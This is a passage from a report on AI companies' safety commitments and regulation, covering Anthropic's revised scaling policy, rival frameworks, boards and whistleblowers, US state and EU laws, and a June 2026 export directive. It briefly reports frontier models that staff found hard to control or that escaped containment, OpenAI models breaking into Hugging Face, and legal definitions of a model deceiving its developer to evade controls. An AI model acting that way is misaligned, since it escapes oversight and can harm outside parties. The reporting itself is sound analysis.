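Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now states that a steady pace of progress would not meet the threshold for requiring outside review, even if progress would be dramatically slower without AI tools. AI could therefore be doing much of the company's research before the requirement applied. Anthropic wants the threshold to catch the start of recursive self-improvement and concedes that this has been hard to define.

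### When Anthropic would still have to delay

The appendix on competitors contains the remaining commitments to delay. The first two rows below apply only to highly capable models.

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close | Delay development and release until it can strongly argue that it has contained catastrophic risk | Ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead |
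| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument | Match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction, and delay if necessary | Doesn't apply if even one of them can't make the argument |
| Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it | Includes no promise to delay |

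None of these commitments requires a delay when a careless rival is close behind. Anthropic rewrote the policy because it thought that situation likely, and the pressure to cut safety work is strongest then. The commitment for a company in the lead may rarely apply. Claude Fable 5.2's clear lead in November lasted eight days, and companies keep their unreleased models secret, so Anthropic would struggle to find clear evidence that nobody else was close.

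In other cases Anthropic decides whether to pause. The company added a sentence in April to make clear that it could still pause when the appendix didn't require it, and the current version promises it "would strongly consider" doing so. The pre-training delay it announced in November looks like such a decision.

Williams and Freund point out that the old policy started from strong safeguards that Anthropic could lower if rivals didn't match them, while the new one starts from weaker safeguards that Anthropic strengthens if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. This change could affect rivals even if both policies would lead Anthropic to the same decision, because rivals act partly on what they expect Anthropic to do, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model. A company that is careful by default gives its rivals more reason to expect restraint than one that waits for them to be careful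 first.

### Why Anthropic gave up the promise

Besides the argument that pausing alone would let less careful companies set the pace, Anthropic (2026) gave practical reasons for the change. The thresholds were much less clear than the company had expected. Its models could pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but those results didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous. More powerful models had also come out by the time such studies finished.

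Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but an ambiguous result persuades few people. Federal politics had also shifted towards competitiveness and growth. Some of the later requirements might also be impossible for a single company to meet. Anthropic cited a report by the research institute RAND, which found that the security needed to stop the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible". The company could have made its later safety levels easy to meet, but thought this would defeat their purpose.

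Anthropic's old policy never forced a pause, but it had some success. To meet the ASL-3 standard, the company built better filters to block requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within months with broadly similar frameworks. The policy's requirements worked best when they were difficult but achievable.

A promise to pause can also discourage honesty. Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that it had crossed a threshold, because that might trigger very expensive safeguards or a halt. Removing those consequences makes it easier for the company to admit that a model is dangerous, but also to release the model after admitting it.

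Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but viewed it more favourably as they studied it. They compared three options for a company that couldn't meet its own standard. It could pause and fall behind, keep the promise on paper and use the exit when the time came, or drop the promise and explain why. They preferred the last option. They had never thought a pause likely, and Anthropic had not weakened any safeguard already in place.

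Williams and Freund still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a credible public signal of danger, and they doubt that a report disclosing high risk would get the same reaction. Anthropic also sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. They suggest that it could have promised minimum staffing for its safety goals, or required the board to approve the release of models above a certain capability, neither of which would have depended on what rivals did. They also worry that other companies will cite Anthropic's example to justify weakening their own promises without publishing anything new in return.

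### The people who thought the policy was binding

Some of Anthropic's critics agree that the old promise was unworkable but still think the company broke its word. Mowshowitz collected their evidence in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them "to a mast", like Ulysses passing the Sirens. Another critic, Ruben Bloom, recalled employees assuring him in 2022 that Anthropic would not push the frontier of AI capabilities. He said that after the company abandoned that idea, the scaling policy became its new argument that it was safe.

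When a critic complained that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic replied publicly that the conditions were "very clear" and quoted the promise. He now says he was describing what the conditions were and never said they couldn't change. Habryka finds this unconvincing because he thinks a company that can change its commitment at any time hasn't committed to much.

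Anthropic has a reasonable defence based on the policy's literal text. It always reserved the right to revise the policy, which had included an exit clause about competitors since 2024. But it had told a government that it was adopting the policy unilaterally, and a senior employee publicly rebuked someone who doubted the commitment to pause. People who took the promise seriously were relying on more than rumours, and according to Mowshowitz, some made career decisions based on such assurances.

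Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, acknowledged that the company had "misjudged what the environment would look like". Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with announcing the change before it had to break the promise, but he expects it to excuse nearly anything by pointing to its rivals' behaviour. He has promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if the company ever pauses for an extended period at significant cost. The November delay is the first real test of his prediction, but at about six weeks it is probably too short to show whether he is right.

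### Competitor clauses at other companies

Since April 2025, OpenAI has had a competitor clause, a provision that lets a company relax its own safety rule because of what rivals do. In its announcement of the revised *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It set four conditions: it would confirm that the risks had actually changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a "more protective" level, presumably meaning more protective than the rival's.

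Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out this clause. It is stricter in one respect than the exit clause Anthropic had then, because it requires a rival to have released a dangerous system, while Anthropic could act when a rival was about to pass a threshold. Requiring a public admission is also useful, since outsiders can see whether OpenAI has made one. The condition about overall risk is much weaker, because OpenAI makes that assessment itself, and a company under pressure can nearly always argue that another dangerous model adds little to the existing danger.

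The *Preparedness Framework* is still in use, but in September 2026 OpenAI announced that it was writing another framework to codify its safety documentation for training. If OpenAI makes that documentation a condition of continuing a training run, a similar exit clause in the new framework could still let the company continue without it.

Other companies have also taken rivals into account. In its *Frontier Safety Framework* of February 2025, Google DeepMind described its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and warned that its own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted something similar. Anthropic took a similar position a year later. In Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, also from February 2025, the threshold depends on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack. If attackers can already get the same help from a rival's model, Meta can argue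 that its own hasn't crossed the threshold, so it doesn't need a separate exception for what competitors do.

xAI's framework of August 2025 included some numerical limits, such as a rule that a model should answer fewer than 1 in 20 forbidden requests in the company's tests. A limit like that doesn't move when a rival releases something careless, and anyone with the test results can tell whether the model meets it. But a company can choose an easy test or change the number later.

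### How well companies keep their promises

The most systematic attempt to measure whether AI companies keep their promises is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). Starting in July 2023, sixteen companies signed up to eight commitments, including testing models before release, sharing information about risks and protecting model weights. The researchers turned these commitments into a detailed rubric and graded each company on what it had publicly disclosed.

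OpenAI scored highest at 83%, but the average was 53%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven of the sixteen scored zero.

The scores measure how much evidence companies gave the public, so a company that discloses more can outscore one with better practices. Some of the eleven companies that scored zero may have protected their models well and said nothing about it, perhaps to avoid helping attackers. Still, outsiders have little reason to trust a promise they can't check, and Wang and colleagues recommend that companies disclose how they meet each commitment in a form that others can verify.

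The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, grades companies on its own criteria rather than on their promises. In the December 2025 edition of its *AI Safety Index*, none of the eight companies assessed scored above C+ overall.

An audit from inside the company can find things that neither method would. Anthropic commissions an outside firm about once a year to check whether the company followed the main procedures in its scaling policy. The firm reviews only procedure, so it could establish whether Anthropic published a Risk Report on time but not whether the report's conclusions were right. Anthropic disclosed the three-day delay in its 2024 evaluations after its own review, and an outsider probably couldn't have discovered it.

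### Boards, trustees and shareholders

People inside a company, most obviously its board, may have the power to enforce a promise that outsiders can't. OpenAI's experience in November 2023 shows how little a board can achieve on its own. The directors dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he hadn't been consistently candid with them. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, investors pressed for his return, and he was back within five days with a mostly new board. The directors had the legal authority to remove him but couldn't run the company without its staff and funding. They also gave the public few details, so they had little support when others objected.

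A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects a majority of Anthropic's directors. Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026) attributes this to the company's October 26, 2026 filing for its public offering. The trustees aren't allowed to hold company stock directly, so they wouldn't directly gain from a release that raised its price.

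The Trust's powers over individual safety decisions are more limited. Under the scaling policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer approve an ordinary Risk Report, then send it to the board and the Trust. If the company's decision to proceed relies heavily on the argument that rivals pose similar risks, both the board and the Trust must approve the report. This gives them a veto in many of the cases where the competitor commitments don't apply. But it gives executives a reason to conclude that a model's risk is low in absolute terms, since they can then approve the report without them.

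In April Anthropic gave the Trust the power to demand an outside review of any Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. This helps trustees who suspect that the executives have underestimated a danger. But the Trust still cannot veto changes to the policy itself. The chief executive and the scaling officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. Trustees who objected to the removal of a promise would have to persuade the directors or, eventually, replace them.

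The founders control the vote on almost everything except the election of those directors. Anthropic's seven co-founders hold, through a company they own, a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity and can do so without losing any of this control, which ends only when the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. The Trust's powers have no end date, but the filing allows them to be amended.

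Once the shares are on sale, this structure prevents investors from outvoting the founders, so they can't force Anthropic to go faster or to slow down for safety. Shareholders would still have some influence. They can sell, and a falling share price affects employees who hold stock and makes it harder for the company to raise money. They can also sue if the company misleads them, so a false statement about safety may cost it more after the offering.

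Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. This makes it easier for directors to defend a delay that reduces profits, but does less to compel a delay they don't want. Under the law of Delaware, where Anthropic is registered, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce the balance, so other people endangered by a careless release couldn't use that law to object.

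### What employees can do

Employees know more than trustees or shareholders about unreleased models, and a frontier developer can't easily replace its best researchers. Under Anthropic's policy, employees can report a suspected violation anonymously, including to an executive who doesn't answer to the scaling officer, and the board receives a quarterly summary of the reports. The company promises to protect whistleblowers from retaliation, and not to use contracts to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public.

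In July, however, Anthropic narrowed its promise to share the full Risk Report with all staff who have regular clearance. It now guarantees the full report to at least 200 people and a minimally redacted version to everyone else with regular clearance. Anthropic explained that some of the information was highly sensitive and that the company was growing. The change is a sensible precaution against leaks, but it leaves fewer people able to notice if the public version is misleading.

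In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that by late November many employees at both companies had stopped believing their strongest internal models could be released safely. She drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates, who described models far more capable than anything on sale that had been difficult and sometimes impossible to control even in internal tests. *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Question Whether Their Most Powerful AI Models Can* (Faisal, 2026), a summary of the Axios report, says staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use, sell narrower products to a limited group, or stop training more powerful models.

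Two dozen anonymous sources can't show how common these fears are among thousands of employees, and some insiders told Axios they considered the problem fixable. But the account fits what the companies have disclosed about their models escaping containment. The companies' responses were also fairly conciliatory. OpenAI told Axios its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, and warned that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

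Anthropic's scaling policy should make some of this public. If the company determines that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than any model it has publicly analysed, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. Worried employees could press for that determination, but the company's leaders make it.

Employees who object more openly can lose their jobs. On October 9, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that an investigation had found the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The researchers dispute this and accuse the company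 of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, the outside evaluator, and replied that talking to METR was his job.

Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing what the researchers shared and what their instructions were. A company needs to control sensitive information, especially when a leak could help someone steal or copy a dangerous model. But it could also use a confidentiality rule to punish an employee for telling an evaluator something embarrassing. California's SB 53 protects employees who report catastrophic risks to the authorities or to certain people within the company, but it doesn't cover reports to outside evaluators.

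The dismissals could discourage other employees from speaking openly, whichever account is true. In a letter, the three researchers wrote that they feared the company's communications about the case had already made people less willing to disagree openly about safety. An employee who is unsure what the rules allow may tell an evaluator less, and the evaluator would have no way of knowing what was left out. OpenAI could reduce that risk by stating in advance what its staff may tell evaluators and by letting someone outside the management chain investigate disputes.

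## Predicting future rules and preparing for them

A company's voluntary promise may later become a legal duty. In September 2025 California required the largest frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them, and New York passed a similar law that December. Companies that already had serious frameworks needed to change little. But preparing early can waste money. In July 2026 the European Union postponed a set of duties six days before the first would have applied. Developers therefore have to estimate how likely a rule is, what it will require and how much notice they will get.

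### How safety frameworks became law

California's legislature first passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have required developers of the most powerful models to test them, hire outside auditors every year and be able to shut the models down promptly. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and asked a group of experts for advice. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), set out principles for future laws without taking a position on any particular bill. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) traces the approach of SB 53 to that report. The state trusts companies to design their own precautions but requires them to disclose evidence that officials can check.

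In *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the California Legislature wrote that the major developers had already made publishing frameworks an "industry best practice". It made publication compulsory because some companies' reporting was inconsistent or insufficient. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which contains the final text of the RAISE Act, includes nearly the same finding.

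Both laws cover general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. Most duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so small firms that build products on other companies' models are exempt.

| Matter | Practice before the laws applied | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Twelve companies had published one by December 2025 | Publish one and follow it | Same, described "in detail" |
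| New models | Leading developers published system cards, which describe a model and its tests | Publish a report by the release date; a system card counts | Same |
| Risks from internal use | Companies chose what to disclose | Send the state a confidential summary every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | Same, but the state must agree to a different schedule |
| Serious incidents | Companies chose what to disclose | Report within 15 days | Report within 72 hours |
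| Changes to the framework | Companies chose whether to explain them | Publish material changes and the reasons within 30 days | Same |
| Maximum penalty | None | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act mostly require documents that companies already had. The larger change is that companies must now report incidents and internal risks to a government agency. Gluck (2026) notes in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* that neither law requires any specific test, which leaves open how much testing is enough. New York also requires large developers to register and disclose their main owners, while California protects whistleblowers.

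California can now fine a company that breaks its own framework up to $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company required to publish one. In the earlier hypothetical case, skipping tests earned an extra $100 million and outsiders had a 50% chance of finding out. The fine would add an expected cost of at most $0.5 million for one violation. If the state proved the violation, the company would have more to fear from lawsuits and lost customers than from the fine.

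The definition of a reportable incident is also narrow. It covers deaths or injuries from stolen model weights or loss of control, and harm from a catastrophe. It includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but only if this materially raises the risk of a catastrophe. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so under these definitions OpenAI might not have had to report it unless its models had deceived the company in that way.

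### Which signals predicted later law

The simplest way to predict regulation is to count bills. MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* counted 1,208 AI bills in state legislatures that year, of which 144 (about 12%) became law. But a company that sells across the country faces many similar bills at once. If ten independent bills each had a 12% chance of passing, there would be a 72% chance that at least one passed. Real bills influence each other, so that figure is only a rough guide.

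Counts also depend on how one treats unfinished bills. *Analyzing the passage of state-level AI bills* (Denford, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) covers 386 bills as they stood in October 2025. Only 15.5% of those on transparency and trust had passed, but 80% were still pending, and more than three-quarters of the rest had passed. Bills on responsible governance had a higher overall pass rate, 38.6%, but many of these concern governments' own operations, so an AI company can learn little from them about its own duties.

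Reading the bills was a better way to predict new rules. In July 2025 the Carnegie Endowment (2025) named California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a Michigan bill as the three most significant recent state bills on frontier AI. The first two became law within six months. The Michigan bill was still not close to approval in mid-2026, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, an analysis by CSIS, a Washington research institute. Illinois, which Carnegie had not named, passed a law ahead of Michigan.

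CSIS compared six state bills with the EU's code of practice, the Seoul commitments and a proposal by Anthropic. The most demanding state bills had failed, while modest ones that resembled industry practice had become law. The leading companies' existing practices were therefore the best guide to the first US frontier laws, partly because those companies helped to shape the laws.

Industry practice was a poorer guide to later rules. On July 6, 2026, Illinois became the first state to require outside audits, according to Dunne (2026) in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*. Before then, a company could reasonably have concluded that such a requirement could not pass, because legislators in both California and New York had dropped one. California's was in a 2025 draft of SB 53 and would have required yearly audits from 2030, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy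 and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* analysis.

Shutdown switches followed a similar path. Based on bills up to June 2026, CSIS judged that the idea had lost support. In July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to write recommendations on shutdown switches, mandatory independent verification, embedded auditors and wider incident reporting, according to Moses. In December, on the first day of the new session, California legislators introduced bills on independent oversight and recursive self-improvement, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). A defeated proposal can come back quickly after an incident because its text is already written.

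States also copy each other, though unevenly. New York's original RAISE Act differed considerably from California's law, but legislators then rewrote it to match, which IAPP's *The new frontier* calls a rapid example of the "Sacramento Effect". The rewrite cut the maximum fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. It also moved the starting date from 90 days after enactment to January 1, 2027. According to Brennen's *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026), by July 2026 only Illinois was about to join the two states with a full frontier law, and Connecticut had adopted just the whistleblower protections. States copied laws on companion chatbots much faster.

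Even an enacted law can change. Colorado passed a broad law against algorithmic discrimination in 2024 and substantially narrowed it in 2026. The federal government may also override state laws. In December 2025 President Trump created a task force to challenge them in court, but his order listed child safety and data centers among the subjects that states could still regulate. States passed many laws on both subjects the next year, and Brennen says the order may have influenced them. A bipartisan draft bill in Congress, the Great American AI Act, would override state laws on AI model development for three years, but according to Newsweek, nobody had formally introduced it by December.

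Court cases can be harder to prepare for than statutes because they apply existing law to things a company has already done. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a federal judge ruled in June 2025 that training on lawfully bought books was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated ones was not. Anthropic later agreed to pay authors and publishers $1.5 billion. After the ruling, other developers could change how they acquired books, but they couldn't undo earlier downloads.

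### When it pays to comply early

Suppose a company can build testing and record-keeping into a product now for $2 million. If it waits and a rule arrives after the product is finished, adding them will cost $10 million. If the chance of such a rule is 30%, waiting costs 0.3 × $10 million = $3 million on average, so preparing early is cheaper.

The company may also guess wrongly about what the rule will require. Suppose that, if the rule comes, there is a 50% chance that the early work is useless for meeting it. The company would then have a 15% chance (0.3 × 0.5) of paying for both the early work and the retrofit. Preparing would cost 2 + 0.15 × 10 = 3.5 on average, more than the 3 it would still cost to wait.

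Preparing early for a rule is worthwhile when it costs less than the expected savings, which are the cost of retrofitting later multiplied by the chance that the rule is adopted and the chance that the early work fits it. If preparing costs a fifth as much as retrofitting and the early work has a 50% chance of fitting, the rule must be more than 40% likely. If the rule is 30% likely, the early work must have more than a two-thirds chance of fitting.

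| Chance of the rule | Chance that early work fits | Cost of preparing | Cost of waiting | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 100% | 2.0 | 3.0 | Preparing |
| 30% | 50% | 3.5 | 3.0 | Waiting |
| 12% | 100% | 2.0 | 1.2 | Waiting |
| 72% | 50% | 5.6 | 7.2 | Preparing |

The last two rows use the chance that a typical state bill passes and the chance that at least one of ten does. A company may therefore decide to wait if it considers only one bill, but to prepare if it considers every state where it sells.

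Early work can also be useful if no law passes. If the tests find faults or reassure customers, and this is worth 1 to the company, the expected cost of preparing in the uncertain case falls from 3.5 to 2.5, which again makes preparing cheaper than waiting. A company should therefore be more willing to pay for tests it finds useful than for paperwork that would serve only one bill. These figures cover only the company's own interest and leave out the harm that tests could prevent to other people.

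### The value of waiting for a vote

Besides preparing now or retrofitting later, the company can often wait for the legislature to vote and then do the work before the rule takes effect. If the hurried work costs 4, this plan costs 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 on average. That is less than the 2 it would spend by preparing now, even if the early work were certain to fit the rule. Preparing now is cheaper only if the hurried work would cost more than about 6.7.

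The economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck explained the general result in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). When a company can't recover the money it invests, faces an uncertain future and can delay its decision, the right to delay has value, much like a financial option. The company gives up that right when it invests, so the investment should bring in enough to cover both its cost and the lost value of waiting. More uncertainty usually makes waiting more valuable. In the example, preparing now saves 1 compared with risking a retrofit, while waiting for the vote saves 1.8.

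This option is valuable only if developers get enough notice of the law. SB 53 took effect about three months after Newsom signed it, which was long enough to write a framework but probably not to build a good testing team. New York gave developers just over a year. A company that waits may also find that its rivals have already hired the best auditors. The California draft that included audits delayed them until 2030 because the auditing industry was still small.

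The company can also spend a little now to make later work cheaper. Suppose it spends 0.5 on records that almost any rule would require, and this lowers the retrofit cost from 10 to 6. Its expected cost is then 0.5 + 0.3 × 6 = 2.3. When the rule's details are uncertain, this is less than the expected cost of full preparation (3.5) or of doing nothing (3).

### Preparations that fit most rules

CSIS compared nine frameworks and found that all of them require developers to write a safety framework, publish at least part of it, assess their models' dangerous abilities and reduce the risks they find. All except Anthropic's proposal also require security measures. Work to meet any of these requirements is unlikely to be wasted.

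Keeping incident records is another safe way to prepare. California and New York ask for the same four things: the date, why the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of a model. A company that can report within 72 hours meets both states' ordinary deadlines. Both states also require a warning within 24 hours if someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Recording more incidents than the current definition covers makes sense because California may widen it, and nobody can reliably reconstruct an AI agent's actions months later without logs.

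Both states can also accept reports made under an equally strict federal rule, so a company's reporting system could still be useful under a federal law on incident reporting.

Outside audits are a less certain way to prepare. Larsen and Lee, two of the scholars who studied managers' reactions to regulation, advise companies to strengthen internal audits and get outside ones before the law requires them, because managers learn from the results. Those results should stay useful under most rules, but the certificate may not. According to Moses, California will require AI auditors to register and meet independence standards from 2029, and an auditor hired today might not qualify.

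A small company that builds products on someone else's model can follow the same approach for much less money. It can record where it uses AI, which tests it ran before each launch, and what complaints it received and how it dealt with them. These records would help it comply with most consumer-protection or discrimination rules, and would help in a lawsuit even if no new rule is adopted.

### How managers react to news of regulation

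Expecting regulation can also make a business use less AI. Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues (2022), in *Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns*, tested this in an online experiment that randomly assigned more than a thousand managers in the United States to read about different kinds of regulation. One group read about a general law like the proposed Algorithmic Accountability Act. Another read about rules from the agency that oversees their industry, such as the Food and Drug Administration for health care or the Federal Trade Commission for retail. Other groups read about existing laws that apply to AI, or about data privacy law.

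The researchers then asked managers about ethical issues, budgets and plans. To measure intended adoption, they asked how many business processes each manager would adopt AI in over the following year, from 0 to 10 or more. Brookings' *How does information about AI regulation affect managers' choices?* reports an average of about 3.4.

Information about prospective regulation made managers rate safety, privacy, discrimination and transparency as more important. It also reduced the number of processes in which they intended to use AI. They planned to spend more on AI strategy, including ethics, and less on training employees and buying AI software.

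Random assignment makes it likely that the information caused these differences, but the experiment measured intentions, not what the companies later did. The experiment is also old, as an early version of *How Would AI Regulation Change Firms' Behavior?* (Lee, Larsen and colleagues, 2019) appeared three years before ChatGPT. Most of the managers were deciding whether to use AI in businesses that sell other things. A retailer can postpone an AI project and keep selling goods, but a frontier developer has little else to sell, so it is more likely to respond by changing its tests, documents or release dates.

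Evidence about frontier developers' responses is less direct. The first safety frameworks appeared two years before SB 53, so they can't have been a response to that bill. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* for California and the EU in May 2026, after the California law took effect, so this looks more like compliance than prediction. Neither case shows how much a company would do to prepare for a law that is likely but not certain.

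### Europe's code and its postponed deadlines

The EU published its code of practice for general-purpose models in July 2025, less than a month before the AI Act's duties for such models began to apply. A company can use the code to show that it complies with the Act. A company that doesn't sign has the same legal duties and must show compliance in another way.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code, though Google warned that the Act and the code could slow AI development in Europe. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, arguing that other parts would harm innovation and that the copyright provisions went too far. Meta refused to sign. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, objected that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act.

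Most frontier developers had already started the work that the safety chapter required. The chapter was also a fairly good guide to the core of the American laws that followed, though a poor one to their scope. CSIS found that the EU's rules cover more models than any US state's, and a wider range of harms, including large-scale manipulation and violations of rights. A developer that prepared for Europe's safety rules had done much of the work required in California, but the American frontier laws did not require its work on manipulation.

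The Act's rules for high-risk systems affect many more ordinary businesses, such as those that sell software for screening job applicants. These rules were due to take effect on August 2, 2026, or a year later for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus moved the dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. It came into force on July 27, 2026, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

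Companies had some warning of the postponement. The technical standards that would explain how to comply were late, and the European Commission had proposed the change in November 2025. But waiting was riskier than it looks in hindsight, because a company that stopped preparing could have missed the original deadline if the amendment had not become law in time.

Companies have published little about what this preparation cost them, but a 2021 study for the Commission gives some idea. Andrea Renda and colleagues estimated that a business without a quality management system would spend €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up, and about €71,400 a year to maintain it. A business that had its system ready for August 2026 would pay roughly €95,000 to maintain it over the 16 extra months before December 2027, and would have spent the setup money earlier than necessary. If the requirements stayed the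 same, the system would still be useful in December 2027, so the business would lose much less than the full cost. Manufacturers that already ran such systems under other safety laws probably lost least.

### The withdrawal order of June 2026

The US government gave Anthropic almost no time to prepare, whereas the EU gave companies more than they expected. That spring, the US government had seemed to be moving towards voluntary cooperation. After Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April because of its hacking abilities, the White House considered reviewing powerful models before release. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, spoke of releasing them only "after they've been proven safe". But the June executive order set up only a voluntary system for companies to give the government early access. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body,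 had also added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to its existing testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.

On June 12, Anthropic received an export control directive barring all foreign nationals from using its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered foreign nationals inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. To ensure compliance, the company switched off both models for every customer, as it explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

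Anthropic had prepared for government scrutiny. In the weeks before Fable's launch, US and British officials, outside firms and its own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards. The directive gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards, and argued that the method exposed only minor software flaws that other public models could also find. This is Anthropic's own account, and the company has a strong interest in making the problem look small.

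The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30. In *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman (2026) linked the government's closer oversight to fears that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia could misuse advanced models. In *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) called the settlement a "fragile truce".

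Someone who followed only bills would have missed this risk, because the government used powers it already had, without a vote or a notice period. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised companies to consider whether they need controls that check users' nationality. With reliable checks, Anthropic might have kept serving Americans. But such checks are intrusive and cost money, and a different order could make them useless. Anthropic's older models stayed available throughout, so business customers who had tested their software with one of those, or with a rival's model, could switch.

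The voluntary system has since become harder to opt out of. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) reported that OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and concluded that the United States now has a licensing system in practice. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to disclose how the framework works. Developers can therefore expect officials to want to see their next models, but they can't look up the standard officials will apply.

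A developer can still leave time for government reviews. The executive order provides for government access up to 30 days before release. For example, a company with five weeks of cyber tests left could let officials examine the model while it finishes those tests, so the review might add no delay. If the company planned to match a rival's release in two weeks, it could offer officials only 14 days and would have less time to respond if they objected.

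## Four product markets where companies acted before the law

Frontier developers began pausing their work only in the summer of 2026, so it is too early to tell how the pauses have affected rivals or the law. Companies that sell narrower AI products have faced similar choices for longer. Some limited a product before any law required it, while others went ahead without waiting for lawmakers to set rules.

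### Facial recognition for the police

Facial recognition software compares a face in a photo or video with a collection of known faces. By 2020 many US police forces were using it to look for suspects, although researchers had found that many systems misidentified people with darker skin more often. On May 25, 2020, a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd, and protests against police racism spread across the country.

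IBM acted first, on June 8, when its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told Congress that the company no longer offered "general purpose" facial recognition software and opposed its use for mass surveillance and racial profiling, according to Axios' *IBM is exiting the face recognition business* (2020). Two days later, Amazon announced in *We are implementing a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition* that it was barring police from using its software for a year but keeping it available to groups that search for missing children and trafficking victims. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, then said the company had no plans to sell the technology to police until there was a national law, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amazon implements a one-year moratorium on police use of its facial recognition*.

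A national law seemed possible, as Democrats in Congress had included limits on federal officers' use of facial recognition in a police reform bill. Amazon hoped its one-year pause on police use would give Congress time to write rules. Pisani (2020) noted in *Amazon Halts Police Use Of Its Facial Recognition Technology For A Year* that the company didn't explain why it had acted at that moment. The ACLU (2020), a civil liberties group, pointed out that it had been campaigning against Amazon's sales of the technology to police for two years. Thorbecke (2020) reported in *Advocacy groups call Amazon's 1-year ban on police use of facial recognition* that other campaigners dismissed the pause as a "public relations stunt".

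None of the three gave up much money. Microsoft said it had no US police customers for the technology, and IBM earned little from it. The Washington Post reported in 2019 that a sheriff's office in Oregon, one of Amazon's best-known police customers, was paying about $7 a month for its searches. The companies might have lost a larger market later, but in 2020 the good publicity was probably worth more to them than the sales.

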